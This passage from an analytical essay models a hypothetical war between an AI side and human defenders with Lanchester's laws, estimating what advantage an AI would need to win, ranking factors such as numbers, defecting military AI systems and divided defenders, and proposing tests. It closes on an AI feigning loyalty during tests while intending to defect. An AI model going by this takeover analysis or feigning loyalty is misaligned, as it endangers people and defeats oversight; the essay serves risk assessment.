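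The square law can require a smaller edge than the linear law. If the defenders have their usual advantage but the AI side has ten times their numbers, the AI side needs an edge of 0.09 under the square law and 0.3 under the linear law. This is because numbers count for more under the square law, which helps the larger side.

The 6.3 in the last row is an average over the AI side, where five of every six units are now defectors. If each defector fights only as well as a defender would in the open, the AI's original units need an edge of about 33, compared with 900 before the defection. Without a defender's advantage, the defectors alone would be an even match for the defenders who stayed loyal. Assuming no defender's advantage may be more realistic, because systems that defect may already be inside the defences.

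All these figures give the AI an even chance of winning. A 90% chance would require a larger edge, but how much larger depends on the model. In the random version of Lanchester's square law, 100 attackers facing 1,000 defenders needed an edge about 20% above break-even. The same increase would raise 900 to roughly 1,080. Under Tullock's contest formula, the edge has to be nine times the break-even value, or 8,100.

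### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the 900 case and changes one assumption at a time. The row on concentration uses the break-even ratio of about 1.5 that Davis considered typical for a whole theatre of war, and assumes it scales to a much smaller attacking force. The last row uses Liang and Zhong's formula for tolerance of losses.

| Change to the starting case | Required edge | Reduction |
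|---|---|---|
| AI side outnumbers the defenders 10 to 1 | 0.09 | 10,000-fold |
| Half the defenders' strength defects | 6.3 | 144-fold |
| Linear law replaces the square law | 30 | 30-fold |
| Defenders fight in ten separate parts | 90 | 10-fold |
| Defenders have no advantage from position | 100 | 9-fold |
| Attacker can concentrate across a theatre | 225 | 4-fold |
| AI side fights to the last unit, defenders stop at 30% losses | 459 | about 2-fold |

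The order of the assumptions depends partly on how large a change we consider for each. If only a tenth of the defenders' strength defects, the required edge falls to about 180, which is a smaller drop than if the defenders are divided into ten parts. If the AI side matches the defenders' numbers instead of outnumbering them ten to one, the required edge falls 100-fold, which is less than if half the defenders' strength defects.

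The effects don't always multiply. Dividing the defenders makes no difference under the linear law. Concentrating on a few sectors is one way to divide the defenders, so counting both could count the same advantage twice.

The number of units on each side comes first, mainly because the square law squares any error in it. Epoch's interval for the number of OpenAI's digital workers spans a factor of 750. If those workers were the fighting units, and the defenders' numbers were fixed, the required edge would vary by a factor of more than 500,000. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. On the same assumptions, a 4.6-fold increase in fighting units would cut the required edge 21-fold in a year. But the defenders could use the new chips too, and if both sides grew by the same factor,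 the ratio wouldn't change.

The choice of what to count can matter more than the accuracy of the count. Suppose an AI with 50 million copies and one million drones faces ten million soldiers. If we count copies, the AI side outnumbers the soldiers five to one and needs an edge of 0.36 under the square law with the usual defender's advantage. If we count drones, it is outnumbered ten to one and needs an edge of 900, which is 2,500 times as large. Drones are the better unit for a land battle and copies are the better unit for a search for software flaws, so one conflict could involve both ratios.

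### Why a benchmark score is not a kill rate

To say whether an AI has reached an edge of 9 or 900, we would have to measure its effectiveness against defenders, which published scores don't do. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page describes a scale that combines many benchmarks to compare models over time. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on it, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Kimi K2.6 scored 152.

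The ratio of the two scores, 1.14, doesn't mean that Fable is 14% more effective at anything, because adding 100 points to every model's score would lower the ratio to 1.09 without changing the models' order or the gaps between them. Only the 22-point gap could be informative, and only if someone had found out how a gap of that size affects a fight.

Chess ratings can predict results because they come from games between opponents, whereas a benchmark usually records whether a model completes a set task with no opponent. To convert benchmark scores into kill rates, analysts would need results from many contests between AI systems and defenders, at different score gaps and force ratios. Those results don't exist for a fight over control of a country, because no AI has fought people for one. Even in chess, where there is plenty of evidence, the number of rating points that made up for a pawn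 varied about twofold.

A lead measured in months raises the same difficulty. Take the AI Security Institute's doubling time of 4.7 months for the length of cyber tasks, and suppose that an AI's kill rate is proportional to task length raised to some power *k*. If the AI side is *m* months ahead, its edge is:

2^(k × m / 4.7)

Doubling the task length doubles the kill rate if *k* is 1, raises it by only 41% if *k* is 0.5, and quadruples it if *k* is 2. The table gives the lead needed for three of the edges calculated above.

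| Required edge | Lead if k = 0.5 | Lead if k = 1 | Lead if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 months | 16 months | 8 months |
| 100 | 62 months | 31 months | 16 months |
| 900 | 92 months | 46 months | 23 months |

Nobody has measured *k*, and it may vary by task. It could be near zero for flying a drone, where the drone's speed sets the limit, and much higher for finding a flaw that weaker models can't find. The doubling time is also uncertain.

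Converting a real lead into an edge gives a wide range of results. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities in October 2026. If defenders had only open-weight models and the attacker had a leading closed one, the formula would give an edge of about 1.6, 2.6 or 6.8 for the three values of *k*. The largest edge would be enough for an attacker with equal numbers against defenders who had twice its effectiveness, but the smallest would not.

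Greater capability also doesn't have to cause greater damage. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced cyber incidents since the launch of Claude Fable 5. Attackers may not have had access to the model's full abilities, or may have targeted companies, and some victims don't know they were attacked. The result therefore can't show that *k* is zero, but it does show why we can't infer damage from a capability score.

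### What tests could measure

Some of the inputs could be measured by experiment. The agent test by Artificial Analysis already measures how many copies a set of chips can run at a given speed, at least for coding. The same approach could measure copies per megawatt for other work, such as searching a network for intruders. A similar trial could build on DARPA's figure of 110 drones per person by having AI systems control the drones while an opponent jams their signals and shoots them down.

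Cyber exercises could help identify which law applies. Organisers could start with equal teams of attacking and defending AI agents on a test network, where each team can disable the other's machines. They would then halve the number of attackers and use more effective ones until the contest was even again. The square law would fit if each remaining attacker had to disable machines four times as fast as before, while the linear law would fit better if twice as fast was enough. Repeating the exercise with the defenders split into separate teams would test how much splitting them weakens them.

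Work in 2025 and 2026 provides parts of such a measurement, but the AI Security Institute's tests had no active defenders, so they give no ratio between the two sides. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users.

That price is closer to a military quantity than a benchmark score, because it is the cost of a weapon. But an attack costing $1,000 could compromise anywhere from zero to millions of computers, depending on how quickly their owners install the patch. We could estimate the edge an AI needs in practice much better with a test that measured both the price of an attack and how long owners take to install the patch.

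Organisers of an exercise like RAND's Robot Insurgency of 2025 could vary how soon the players detect the AI and how long countries take to help each other. The results could show whether the defenders would fight as one force or as ten, but they wouldn't provide a kill rate.

Defection ranks near the top of the list but is harder to test. An army can count the weapons its AI systems could use without human approval, which gives an upper limit on the strength those systems could take with them directly. But an exercise can't easily show how much of that strength would change sides, because an AI that intended to defect would have a reason to behave loyally during the test.
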